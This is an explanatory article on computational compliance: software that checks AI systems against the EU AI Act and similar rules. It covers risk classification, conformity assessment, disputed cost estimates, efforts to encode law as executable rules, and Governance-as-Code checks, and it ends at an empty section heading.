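# Computational compliance: checking AI systems against regulation by machine

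## What AI rules require and how compliance is checked today

Computational compliance uses algorithms to check an AI system against regulation throughout the system's life and, where possible, to restore compliance when it lapses. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gives the term its fullest meaning, which is software that keeps steering a system towards compliance as the system, its data and the law change. Existing tools do much less. Most either assess a provider's documents or test a model or dataset, then report to a person. In this field, a checker is any software that judges whether an AI system meets a legal requirement, from a short script to a large language model.

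Compliance involves three tasks. For software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for an employer, someone must first find out which rules apply, which depends on what the software is for, where it is sold and who uses it. Someone must then judge whether the software meets each rule and fix any failures, perhaps by retraining the model on better data or perhaps only by rewriting a page of the manual. An error in the first task undermines the other two. If a checker wrongly decides that the law does not cover the software, nobody will go on to examine its training data.

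Most of the published work uses the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as its test case. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act.

### How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It permits high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software for recruitment, under strict obligations. Limited-risk systems mainly face transparency requirements, and the Act leaves everything else largely unregulated.

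One recruitment product can contain functions from all four risk categories. The function that ranks applicants is high-risk. A feature that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews would be banned, since the Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to job candidates. A chatbot that answers questions about the vacancy must make clear that it is a machine. The rules impose no special duties for a tool that only finds a free interview slot.

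An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses that also make a system high-risk, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and biometrics. Annex III systems are excepted if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants normally involves profiling. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before release.

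Most of the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider is, broadly, the party that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, which here is the software company. The deployer is the party that uses the system, which here is the employer.

### The duties in Articles 9 to 15

The core requirements for high-risk systems are in seven articles, and they fall mainly on the provider.

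| Article | What the provider must do | For the applicant-ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Identify the risk that the ranking marks down people with career breaks, reduce it, and test against measures chosen beforehand |
| 10 | Govern the training, validation and test data, and examine them for bias | Check that the past applications used for training resemble the people who will apply |
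| 11 | Write technical documentation before release and keep it current | Describe how the company built, tested and controls the ranking model |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Record the events needed to trace a faulty ranking |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | Tell the employer how accurate the rankings are, and for whom they are less accurate |
| 14 | Design the system for human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, ignore or reverse a ranking |
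| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keep rankings stable across CV layouts, and resist applicants who hide instructions in their CVs |

An assessor will usually learn about the other six duties from the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act sets its minimum contents, which include a description of the system and its development, the data, the test results, the oversight measures, the risk management system and the standards that the provider applied. The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, give this information on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The European Parliament and Council introduced the form to reduce paperwork, but a form with fixed fields is also easier for software to process than a free-form report.

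Some duties conflict with other law unless the legislator makes an exception. To find out whether the ranking disadvantages an ethnic group, the company may need data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law tightly restricts. A new Article 4a permits the company to process this data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and requires the company to delete it once the bias has been corrected.

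The harder problem for a checker is the wording. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 10 requires data that are sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Lawyers call such terms open-textured, meaning that applying them takes judgement, and the law sets no numerical threshold. A program can check whether a log exists, but someone has to judge whether a ranking model with a given error rate is accurate enough for hiring nurses, and the Act leaves the initial judgement to the provider.

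### Conformity assessment: who does the checking

Before the ranking software goes on sale, the company must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU took this procedure from product safety law, and so departed from the model of its earlier digital laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

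One route is internal control, in which the provider assesses itself. It checks that its quality management system (its procedures for governing design, testing, data and complaints) meets Article 17, and it checks the technical documentation against the requirements. It also checks that the actual design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. This route applies to the applicant-ranking system, so no outsider needs to examine it before an employer starts using it.

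In the other route, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, assesses the quality management system and the documentation. It can ask for further evidence or run its own tests, and it issues a certificate and carries out periodic audits. Among the Annex III uses, notified bodies currently assess only biometric systems, according to the European Parliament and Council, and providers of those systems can often choose internal control instead if they apply harmonised standards in full. AI in regulated products follows the procedure of the relevant product law. Where that law lets manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards, they may do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

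For most Annex III systems, the first user of a checker would be the company whose product it checks. That company would want a quick answer, and probably a favourable one.

A provider must carry out a new assessment after any substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Suppose the ranking model learns every month from the employer's latest hiring decisions. These updates are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed their nature and limits in advance and assessed them. An unplanned update that makes the model less accurate for older applicants may well be one. An employer that substantially modifies the software becomes its provider in law and takes on the duty to assess it. The original company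 must then supply documentation, details of known failure modes and technical access. Deciding whether a change is substantial is itself a compliance judgement, which must be made every month for a system that changes monthly.

### Harmonised standards

Companies that make lifts or toys usually follow harmonised standards rather than work from the text of the law alone. These are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a product must show that it does not conform. In its request for AI standards, the Commission limited the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that a given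 standard covers.

Standards matter for automation because they can replace the word "appropriate" with a defined procedure, a metric or a list of records. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and wanted new ones where international standards did not fit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, has different aims and definitions from the quality management system that the Act requires.

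Work on the standards missed a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The first standard to appear was EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. The remaining standards were still in development that month.

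EN 18286 helps the software company organise itself, but it does not specify how accurate the ranking must be or how to measure bias in it. Until the other standards are available, anyone who builds a checker for Articles 9 to 15 has to interpret the open-textured terms themselves, and that interpretation carries no presumption of conformity.

### The timetable, and rules outside the EU

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, except the newest, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the applicant-ranking software, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in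 regulated products. The European Parliament and Council explained that standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly, which threatened to raise the cost of compliance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the requirements themselves excessive and the amendment "more cosmetic than real", a way of buying time.

The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. If the company first sells its ranking software before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that software only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because of these dates, nobody has yet enforced Articles 9 to 15, so researchers have no official decisions to compare with a checker's findings.

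Rules outside the EU place quite different demands on the same software. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects or favours people of each sex and ethnic group, and divides it by the rate for the most favoured group. Given the data, a program can do this in seconds. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, but the law sets no minimum ratio. China's 2023 rules on generative AI focus on services offered to the public. They restrict what these services may produce, and require providers whose services can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Documents that satisfy one regime may contain little that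 another requires, so a checker needs separate rules, and often separate evidence, for each.

### From building codes to AI systems

The idea of checking compliance by machine is much older than AI regulation. In 1966 the engineer Steven Fenves proposed writing the rules for structural design as decision tables, which a computer could apply to the dimensions of a beam. By the early 2000s Singapore had a system that checked digital building plans against parts of its building code. Finance adopted automated checks for speed. Since 2010 United States regulators have required brokers with direct market access to run automated controls that stop an order before it breaches set limits, and in 2017 British regulators tested reporting rules that a bank's computers could execute. These projects relied on what is now called policy code, which is a rule written as a program that returns pass or fail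 when given data. They checked quantities such as corridor widths and credit limits, for which the rule already contained a number.

Marino and Lane quote Szostek's 2021 suggestion that the way to regulate an algorithm is with another algorithm that contains the legal standards. Their proposal first appeared as *Specifying Computational Compliance for AI*, a workshop paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, and in a fuller version in January 2026. It adds automatic repair to inspection and repeats both until the AI system passes. They outline a field of research and did not build the compliance system they describe.

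### False passes and false alarms

A checker can wrongly find that a non-compliant system complies (a false pass) or that a compliant system does not (a false alarm). The ranking software might get a false pass because the checker read last year's documentation or because a supplier misdescribed the training data. It might get a false alarm because its logs exist but the checker never received them. Marino and Lane call a false pass a false positive and a false alarm a false negative, since they treat "compliant" as the positive result. In medical tests, by contrast, a positive result usually means a problem. They consider a false pass more serious because it leaves the defect in place and can lead to penalties or harm to people. A false alarm leads to unnecessary repairs, which may damage a system that already complied.

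Some false passes come from bad evidence rather than bad judgement, so a better checker will not remove them. The remedy is attestation, which gives someone who cannot inspect a model, dataset or test directly technical proof that a statement about it is true.

A checker with high precision and recall can still pass many non-compliant systems. Suppose 60 of 100 systems comply, and a checker passes 55 of those 60 along with 10 of the 40 that do not. Its precision, the share of its passes that are correct, is 55 out of 65, or 85%. Its recall, the share of compliant systems that it passes, is 55 out of 60, or 92%. Yet it passes a quarter of the non-compliant systems. If 95 of the 100 systems had complied, a checker with the same error rates would have had a precision of almost 99% while still passing a quarter of the non-compliant ones. Marino and Lane nonetheless treat high precision and a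 low rate of false passes as the same goal.

Either kind of error is also possible only if there is a right answer. There is one when a log is missing, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate", and then it is unclear whether the checker has made a mistake. Marino and Lane accept that such grey areas, if compliance really has them, put the value and viability of the whole approach at risk.

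## The case that manual checking cannot keep up

Marino and Lane argue that people cannot keep AI systems compliant by hand, and that algorithms will have to take over the job. Their argument has four premises:

1. Assessing an AI system against a law such as the AI Act is expensive.
2. AI systems contain many models and datasets, often from outside suppliers, and are becoming too complex for people to examine.
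3. The systems change faster than people can assess them.
4. Products sold worldwide must meet the rules of several countries, which adds to the work.

Marino and Lane consider computational compliance inevitable and believe that manual checking would fail even if cost did not matter, so their conclusion depends mainly on complexity and speed. Both premises start from the established facts that companies build products out of other companies' models and update software continually. But they also rely on predictions that systems with hundreds of AI agents will become common and that human assessors will fall behind. Marino and Lane give no figures for how often high-risk systems change. The cost premise also rests on forecasts, most of them from one study, because no company has yet had to complete an assessment under the Act.

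### The study behind the cost figures

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models judge compliance, reports that an assessment can take two and a half days, cost €7,500 and account for up to 17% of an AI project's total expense. Marino and Lane also mention costs of up to €400,000 for some types of system. These figures describe different things, since if €7,500 were 17% of a project's cost, the project would cost only about €44,000.

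All four figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while preparing the Act. Later papers often cite intermediate sources. For the €7,500, for example, Marino and colleagues cite *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021), which reviewed the Commission's analysis rather than measuring costs itself.

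The law did not yet exist, so Renda and colleagues could not observe companies complying with it. Instead, they estimated how long each task would take, priced the time at a standard wage and asked industry experts whether the results looked reasonable.

### Which companies the 17% describes

The 17% refers to a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Renda and colleagues estimated that an average company would need 343 hours a year to meet five draft requirements covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. At €32 an hour, that costs €10,977. They added €18,300 for security testing, extra data and a fifth of a full-time employee. The total is €29,277, or 17.2% of €170,000.

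This is the cost for a company that does none of the required work already, as CEPS, the think tank that led the study, stressed in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). A company that already tests its models for accuracy, as most would, has less to add. When Renda and colleagues subtracted work that companies would do anyway, the cost fell to €18,629, or 11%. That figure is a projection for 2025 and relies on the rough assumptions that existing practice could save a company at most half the cost and that industries which use more data are better prepared.

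Other choices in the study may make the 17% too low. Most of the experts at one workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and the estimates leave out fees for outside lawyers and consultants. The study also calls the €29,277 an annual cost, but its totals for the EU economy count it only for each year's new systems, so it is unclear whether a company would pay it once or five times for a system used for five years.

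The 17% figure became well known through Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller appears to have applied the figure to all AI investment. The study's higher forecast for EU investment from 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But most AI systems are not high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15% to be, and Renda and colleagues assumed 10%. Using that share and accounting for existing practice, they estimated that compliance would cost the EU economy €347 million to €726 million in 2025, excluding the cost of conformity assessment.

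The true share of AI systems that are high-risk is still unknown. Even a low share would be little help to a company that makes only recruitment software, since its whole business may be high-risk.

### Two and a half days and €7,500

These figures cover only one step of an outside assessment, in which a notified body reads the documentation for one product. Renda and colleagues expected the reading to take one to two and a half days at €400 an hour, for a fee of €3,000 to €7,500. The company must first write the documentation, which costs €10,000 to €30,000. The notified body also audits the company's quality management system, for €32,550 to €65,100.

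The estimates come largely from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching a medical device. Six of the 11 experts who answered a survey at the workshop considered these figures the most realistic. For a different procedure, in which the notified body also tests the product, the estimate was 53 hours, or about seven working days.

The company that makes the applicant-ranking software would pay neither fee, because it assesses itself, but its own staff would have to do the reading and testing. Nobody has published an estimate of how long that takes under the final Act, so two and a half days is at best a rough substitute.

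### Up to €400,000

The highest estimate is for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system that brings one AI product to market. Renda and colleagues put its first-year costs at between €264,400 and €401,450. The upper figure includes about €160,000 for setting up the quality management system, €62,550 for setting up and auditing an information security system, and €62,400 for an employee to keep everything up to date. A company that only had to upgrade an existing quality management system would pay between €189,150 and €246,200.

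The €400,000 figure depends mostly on the type of company, though Marino and Lane tie it to types of AI system. It also includes the cost of outside audits, which most providers of Annex III systems can avoid. Without those audits, the range for the company with no quality system falls to €187,300–€287,300, not counting what the company pays its own staff to carry out the assessment.

Mueller wrote that a typical small or medium-sized company that "deploys" a high-risk system could face the full €400,000. That is wrong for deployers, because an employer that only uses the ranking software does not have to build a quality system for it. CEPS objected that Mueller had probably added two separate figures from the study, one for setting up the quality system and one for maintaining it for a year. But the study itself gives that total in its section on smaller companies.

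The more serious disagreement is over whether to count the quality system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff call it "misleading" to do so, because most companies that make AI systems already have one. But Renda and colleagues thought smaller companies were less likely to have one. The €400,000 is therefore a plausible upper estimate for a small newcomer that needs outside certification, but too high for nearly everyone else.

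### More recent estimates

BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) is the best recent evidence on what outside assessment costs. It lists what BSI, a certification company, plans to charge once it becomes a notified body for AI. Assessing a system's documentation, and where necessary its data and models, will take at least three days at €4,356 a day. The total of at least €13,068 is nearly three-quarters more than the €7,500 in the 2021 study. BSI will also charge €2,390 for each day spent on the quality management system, and new clients will pay an application fee of at least €6,535. Small companies will get 15% off.

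The number of days depends partly on how complete the documentation is and how often BSI has to ask for more evidence. A checker that found gaps before the company applied could therefore reduce the bill without replacing the human assessor.

For companies that assess themselves, the only figures available are modelled estimates and totals. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, estimated that a provider with revenue of about €23 million would spend about €301,200 on compliance, or 1.3% of revenue, and need the equivalent of 2.75 full-time staff for it. Another method in the same paper gave almost €4 million for the same company. Intellera called its model a first attempt that still needed testing against real costs.

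When the Commission proposed the simplified documentation for smaller companies in November 2025, Eunews (2025) reported expected savings of at least €225 million a year. If that is right, paperwork is a substantial expense, but a shorter form can reduce that expense without any AI.

### Outside suppliers and foreign rules

The complexity premise is most convincing for data. A program can search millions of CVs for duplicates, missing values and under-represented groups, while no person could read them all. But the Act does not require a person to inspect every record, and assessors could work from samples, as financial auditors have long done.

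Companies that use outside models often lack the information they need to check compliance. Suppose the ranking software uses an open-source language model to read CVs, and the model's developers never described their training data. Neither more assessors nor a faster checker could fill that gap. Renda and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2021. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, mentions reports that compliance information is hard to get for high-risk systems, particularly those that use open-source models. Software can help by tracking which supplier provided what information, but only when suppliers provide it.

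The premise about several countries' rules is true, since the EU, China and New York City already place different demands on AI products. Marino and Lane infer that compliance will take more than 17% of a global product's cost, but they do not estimate how much more. But the costs of complying with each law will not simply add up, because one piece of work can serve several laws. For example, the selection rates from a New York bias audit would also help the software company look for bias under the AI Act.

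### How much work do frequent updates create?

Suppose a company has 40 high-risk systems and updates each every two weeks. That produces 1,040 versions a year. If each version takes 2.5 days to assess, the work comes to 2,600 person-days, or about 12 full-time assessors working 220 days a year. Assessors may be hard to find. Marino and colleagues found so few lawyers with expertise in the Act who were willing and available to label the examples in AIReg-Bench that they accepted others with more general legal training.

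The Act does not require this much work, because only substantial modifications need a new assessment. The table shows how the number of assessors falls, first using the 2.5 days that Renda and colleagues allowed for reading documents, and then using their 53 hours for reading, auditing and testing.

| Versions that need a new assessment | Assessments a year | Assessors needed at 2.5 days each | Assessors needed at 53 hours each |
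|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,040 | 11.8 | 33.4 |
| One in ten | 104 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| One per system per year | 40 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The shares in the last two rows are illustrative. The real share will depend on how strictly authorities interpret "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) listed guidelines on that question as still to come.

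Someone must still decide whether each of the 1,040 updates is substantial. At two hours per decision, this would take 277 person-days a year, nearly three times as long as reassessing every system once at 2.5 days each. Most of that time would be spent comparing each new version with the old one for changes in accuracy or purpose, repetitive work that suits software. Minor updates also create other work, such as keeping the documentation current. Renda and colleagues allowed one full-time employee for this kind of upkeep in a company with one product.

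The example does not support the claim that a system will have changed before people finish assessing it. An assessor who needs 2.5 days can finish within the ten working days between updates, and so can one who needs 53 hours. With enough staff, the company could keep up. The claim is much stronger for a system that changes daily or learns continuously from new data.

The case is also stronger where an outside body assesses the system, because the process can take far longer than the work itself. Renda and colleagues compared AI assessment with two national schemes for certifying the security of IT products. The French scheme takes around three months and the Dutch one up to two. In three months, a system updated every two weeks would change about six times. Outside bodies may also lack the necessary skills. Experts told Renda and colleagues that notified bodies seldom, if ever, test medical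 products containing software themselves, partly because they lack the expertise and partly for fear of liability if they miss a defect.

### Are missing standards the bigger problem?

Late standards, guidance and national authorities, rather than a shortage of assessors, have so far delayed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) reports that these gaps made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Commission, companies and other interested parties repeatedly said that they often needed clearer explanations of the rules more than changes to them.

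Neither more staff nor an automated checker could determine what counts as "appropriate" accuracy for the ranking company, although the checker might return a confident answer that obscures the uncertainty. In this respect, the case for automation depends on the same standards that human assessors are waiting for.

Advocates of automation have two replies. First, EPRS's list of shortages also includes compliance tools. Second, the lack of standards should be temporary, but companies will still need to check each new version. Once the standards exist, companies will have more to check, and more of it will be suitable for automated checking. Both replies are reasonable, but they concern a workload that does not exist yet.

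### The burden on small companies

Even if the total cost to the economy is modest, small companies pay more relative to their size. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 50 employees and no quality management system would pay between €216,000 and €319,000 in its first year, about 80% of what a company twice as large would pay. This is partly because they assumed that half the cost of setting up and auditing these systems is the same for companies of any size. Some interviewees said they might avoid regulated AI altogether because of the expense.

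The compliance burden on small companies could be reduced without AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the Commission's 2025 proposal would let small and medium-sized companies use simplified quality-system rules previously limited to the very smallest companies. Intellera estimated that help from publicly funded innovation hubs and test facilities would lower its cost estimate from €301,200 to €229,444.

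An automated checker could reduce some compliance costs more than others. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, distinguish administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. They expect AI to make many compliance tasks cheap. For the ranking company, software might draft the technical documentation, compare versions and flag missing test results. If tests show that the ranking treats older applicants unfairly, the company will still have to pay for better data or a different model.

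## Turning legal text into checks a machine can run

Before a program can check the applicant-ranking software, someone has to turn the law into tests. That takes five steps:

1. Split the article into separate duties.
2. Work out who owes each duty, from when, and with what exceptions.
3. Choose something measurable to stand for the duty.
4. Set the value that counts as a pass.
5. Write the test.

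Splitting up an article and assigning its duties mostly takes careful reading. Choosing a measure and a pass mark requires decisions that the law often leaves open, and writing the test is then ordinary programming.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is easy to misread. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 2 directs the Commission, not the provider, to encourage the development of benchmarks. Paragraph 4 says that backup systems may help to achieve robustness, and a check that treated this suggestion as a duty would fail every product without a backup. Another sentence applies only to systems that keep learning after release. The article also says that high-risk systems "shall be designed" in a certain way, but it doesn't say by whom. Article 16 makes the provider responsible, yet Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from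 a German research institute, applies the article to deployers as well. A checker built on that reading would expect the deployer to hold the provider's test reports.

Fraunhofer FOKUS avoids setting thresholds by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the accuracy, error rates and limits are documented and whether robustness tests are complete. Software can check these easily, but a ranking model with a high error rate would pass if the company had documented the rate.

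### Rules written by hand

Researchers have translated laws into logic for decades. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a group at Imperial College London that published parts of the British Nationality Act as executable rules in 1986.

Legal rules usually have exceptions, and the exceptions may have exceptions of their own. Defeasible logic handles this by ranking the rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which encodes laws for robots, distinguishes strict rules, whose conclusions always follow, from defeasible rules, which a conflicting rule of higher rank can override. In simplified form, the AI Act's test for whether recruitment software is high-risk needs three defeasible rules:

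- A system with a use listed in Annex III is high-risk.
- A system that performs only a narrow procedural task is not high-risk. This overrides the rule on Annex III uses.
- An Annex III system that profiles people is high-risk. This overrides the rule on narrow tasks.

A program given the right facts will apply these rules correctly every time, but establishing the facts may be most of the work. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) expresses the Act's bans as a formula under which a system is banned if and only if it performs at least one prohibited practice. The formula does not help anyone decide whether a feature that scores applicants' enthusiasm on video is inferring their emotions.

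Some researchers express doubt about the facts as a number. *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (2026) writes 14 of the Act's rules as lists of conditions, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and compares three ways of combining these values. A rule applies if the combined confidence exceeds 0.5. Suppose a rule has two conditions and the checker is 0.7 confident of each. The Gödel method takes the lower value, 0.7, so the rule applies. The product method multiplies them to get 0.49, and the Łukasiewicz method adds them and subtracts one to get 0.4, so the rule does not apply under either. The choice of method, which the Act never mentions, could therefore decide whether a product is high-risk. The paper's 1,035 test cases cannot show which method is legally right, because the lead author, a certified AI Act practitioner with an engineering background, labelled them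 without independent legal review.

Writing rules in fully formal terms is also laborious. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reimplemented the logic behind DAPRECO, a large collection of rules from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One example is a rule that anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. Its formal version needs eight variables to track people, times and events, and Wiles concedes that "no lawyer will ever write it".

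Wiles's program also cannot yet work out what someone must do after breaking a rule. Suppose a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but a cottage with a dog must have a fence and a warning sign. An owner with a dog is breaking the rules and must build a fence that they would otherwise forbid. AI law contains similar duties, such as correcting a non-compliant product and informing the companies that use it. Software meant to restore compliance would have to handle them.

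### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a link from a product to its intended use. An ontology defines the categories and relationships that the graph can contain. *DAOnt* (2026) lists three ontologies related to the AI Act: AIRO for the risks of AI systems, VAIR for the vocabulary of risk assessment, and TAIR for the Act's clauses and ISO standards. A company could use such a graph to trace one test result to every clause and standard it supports.

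Graphs are better suited to classifying a system than to deciding whether it meets its obligations. Wiles explains that a program can use OWL, the usual language for ontologies, to infer which category something belongs to, but that neither OWL nor the common mark-up languages for legal texts define which obligations follow from a set of facts. A graph could establish that the ranking software is a recruitment system, and so probably high-risk, but separate rules would have to determine whether its accuracy was good enough.

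### Extraction by language models

Language models could remove the manual work. Chaudhri and colleagues want to use them to extract who is regulated, what that party must or must not do and when, under what conditions, and with which exceptions.

The danger is that code can run but contain the wrong rule. Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into code, and three of the translations had this defect. Two placed obligations on the wrong people, even though a comment in one of them gave the correct answer. The third measured a distance incorrectly. Four statements are a tiny sample, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Chaudhri and colleagues say that newer models are significantly more reliable at extracting structure from regulations.

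A larger study found similar errors even after several rounds of automated review. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent wrote a scenario, a formal rule and a set of facts for an article of the GDPR. Four others scored the result for realism, structure, logic and legal accuracy, and the first agent revised its work until the average score reached a threshold, initially 70 out of 100. Of the 400 samples that passed, human annotators picked 120 that looked unambiguous, sorted them into good and bad cases, and gave them to a legal expert.

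The agents did well where a right depends on a short list of conditions. For example, they correctly encoded a customer's right to move personal data from one fitness app to another. In the problematic cases, the generated rules tended to be too permissive. In one, a manufacturer hired a health provider to examine its machine operators. The law allowed the provider to process the operators' medical data, but the generated rule treated the manufacturer and the provider as a single actor. As a result, the program was internally consistent but wrongly allowed the manufacturer's HR department to use the workers' anxiety scores and medication records.

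Missing information also causes problems. The software that applied the rules treated any fact not supplied as not established, so if nobody recorded that an exception applied, the software proceeded as if none did. Breaches by omission are also easy to miss because they may leave no record. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that automated review cannot reliably detect such errors and that people must still check the legal meaning of each rule.

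### Governance-as-Code

Most attempts to build legal rules into AI development are still designs or prototypes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and finds that relatively few evaluated their methods in realistic conditions. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents a set of pass-or-fail checks for the AI Act and compares it with a manual audit of two company systems.

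They argue that lawmakers wrote the Act with predictive AI in mind, such as a model that scores loan applications, and that its requirements leave seven gaps for systems that generate text.

| Requirement | Gap for generative systems |
|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | The same question can produce different answers, and the documents that the system looks up can change too |
| Data documentation (Articles 11 and 53) | A company using another firm's model sees only a summary of its training data, and its own document collection may change daily |
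| Continuous risk management (Article 9) | New prompts or documents change the system's behaviour but may not count as a substantial modification |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | An AI agent may act before anyone can intervene |
| Robustness (Article 15) | There are endless possible outputs, and "appropriate" gives no pass rate |
| Foreseeable risks (Article 9) | Some abilities emerge unexpectedly, so nobody can list their risks in advance |
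| Bias (Article 10) | Bias may lie in tone or emphasis, with no decision to count |

Some of these gaps, such as the lack of a pass rate for robustness, also affect predictive systems.

To close the gaps, Paul and Nandy wrote 43 criteria in six modules.

| Module | Criteria | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | Sources of training data and versions of the documents the system looks up |
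| Output monitoring | 5 | Bias tests, transparency records and marking of AI-generated content |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | Human approval for irreversible actions, and later or sample-based review for others |
| Robustness testing | 9 | Results of simulated attacks |
| Risk registry | 8 | Changes in outputs, documents, prompts, model add-ons and abilities |
| Audit logging | 7 | Complete, tamper-evident logs that an assessor can search by article |

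The criteria are written in Rego, the policy language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source tool for enforcing rules on software. They run before release, at release and while the system is in use, and each result goes into a record linked to an article of the Act. One criterion checks whether the supplier of the underlying model has published, in machine-readable form, the summary of training data that Article 53 requires, but not whether the summary is true. Another compares a digital fingerprint of the system's document collection with the one taken at the last assessment, and requires a reassessment if they differ. Correcting a typo also changes the fingerprint, so this criterion will raise many alarms over harmless edits.

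### How Governance-as-Code sets a robustness threshold

The threshold for robustness tests comes from a formula:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the pass rate the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop the provider will accept. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If the provider claims 97% and tolerates a drop of two percentage points, and the floor is 90%, the threshold is 95%. The system passes if its measured rate is at least that high. Paul and Nandy record all three inputs and their sources so an assessor can challenge them.

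The formula gives providers an incentive to claim less. A provider that claimed only 91% would face a threshold of 90%, five points lower than its more ambitious competitor's. Only the floor prevents a provider from setting its own threshold, and without a harmonised standard it also has some freedom to choose the floor.

### Eight proxies for bias

To test for bias in free text, Paul and Nandy keep a request the same and change one detail about the user: age band, income bracket, region or nationality, or apparent gender. They then measure eight features of the answers:

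- how positive the advice is
- whether it stresses caution or opportunity
- how much it hedges
- how strongly it tells the user what to do
- its reading level
- how many claims it makes
- how often it includes disclaimers or refuses
- how many specific figures it gives

A statistical test checks each feature for differences between groups, with a correction for running eight tests at once. The system passes only if no difference is statistically significant.

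Under that pass condition, a provider can make its system more likely to pass by testing it less, because small samples rarely produce significant differences. A very large sample could fail a system over a difference too small to matter. The software reports the size of each difference but does not use it to decide the result. Setting a minimum sample size and a smallest difference that matters would solve this, but it would require two more numbers that the law does not supply.

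Some differences may also be justified. A financial adviser might reasonably recommend more caution to a 70-year-old than to a 25-year-old. The test can show that advice varies with age, but a person has to judge whether the variation is unfair. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their proxies simplify the problem and will miss other kinds of bias.

### Two systems and a manual audit

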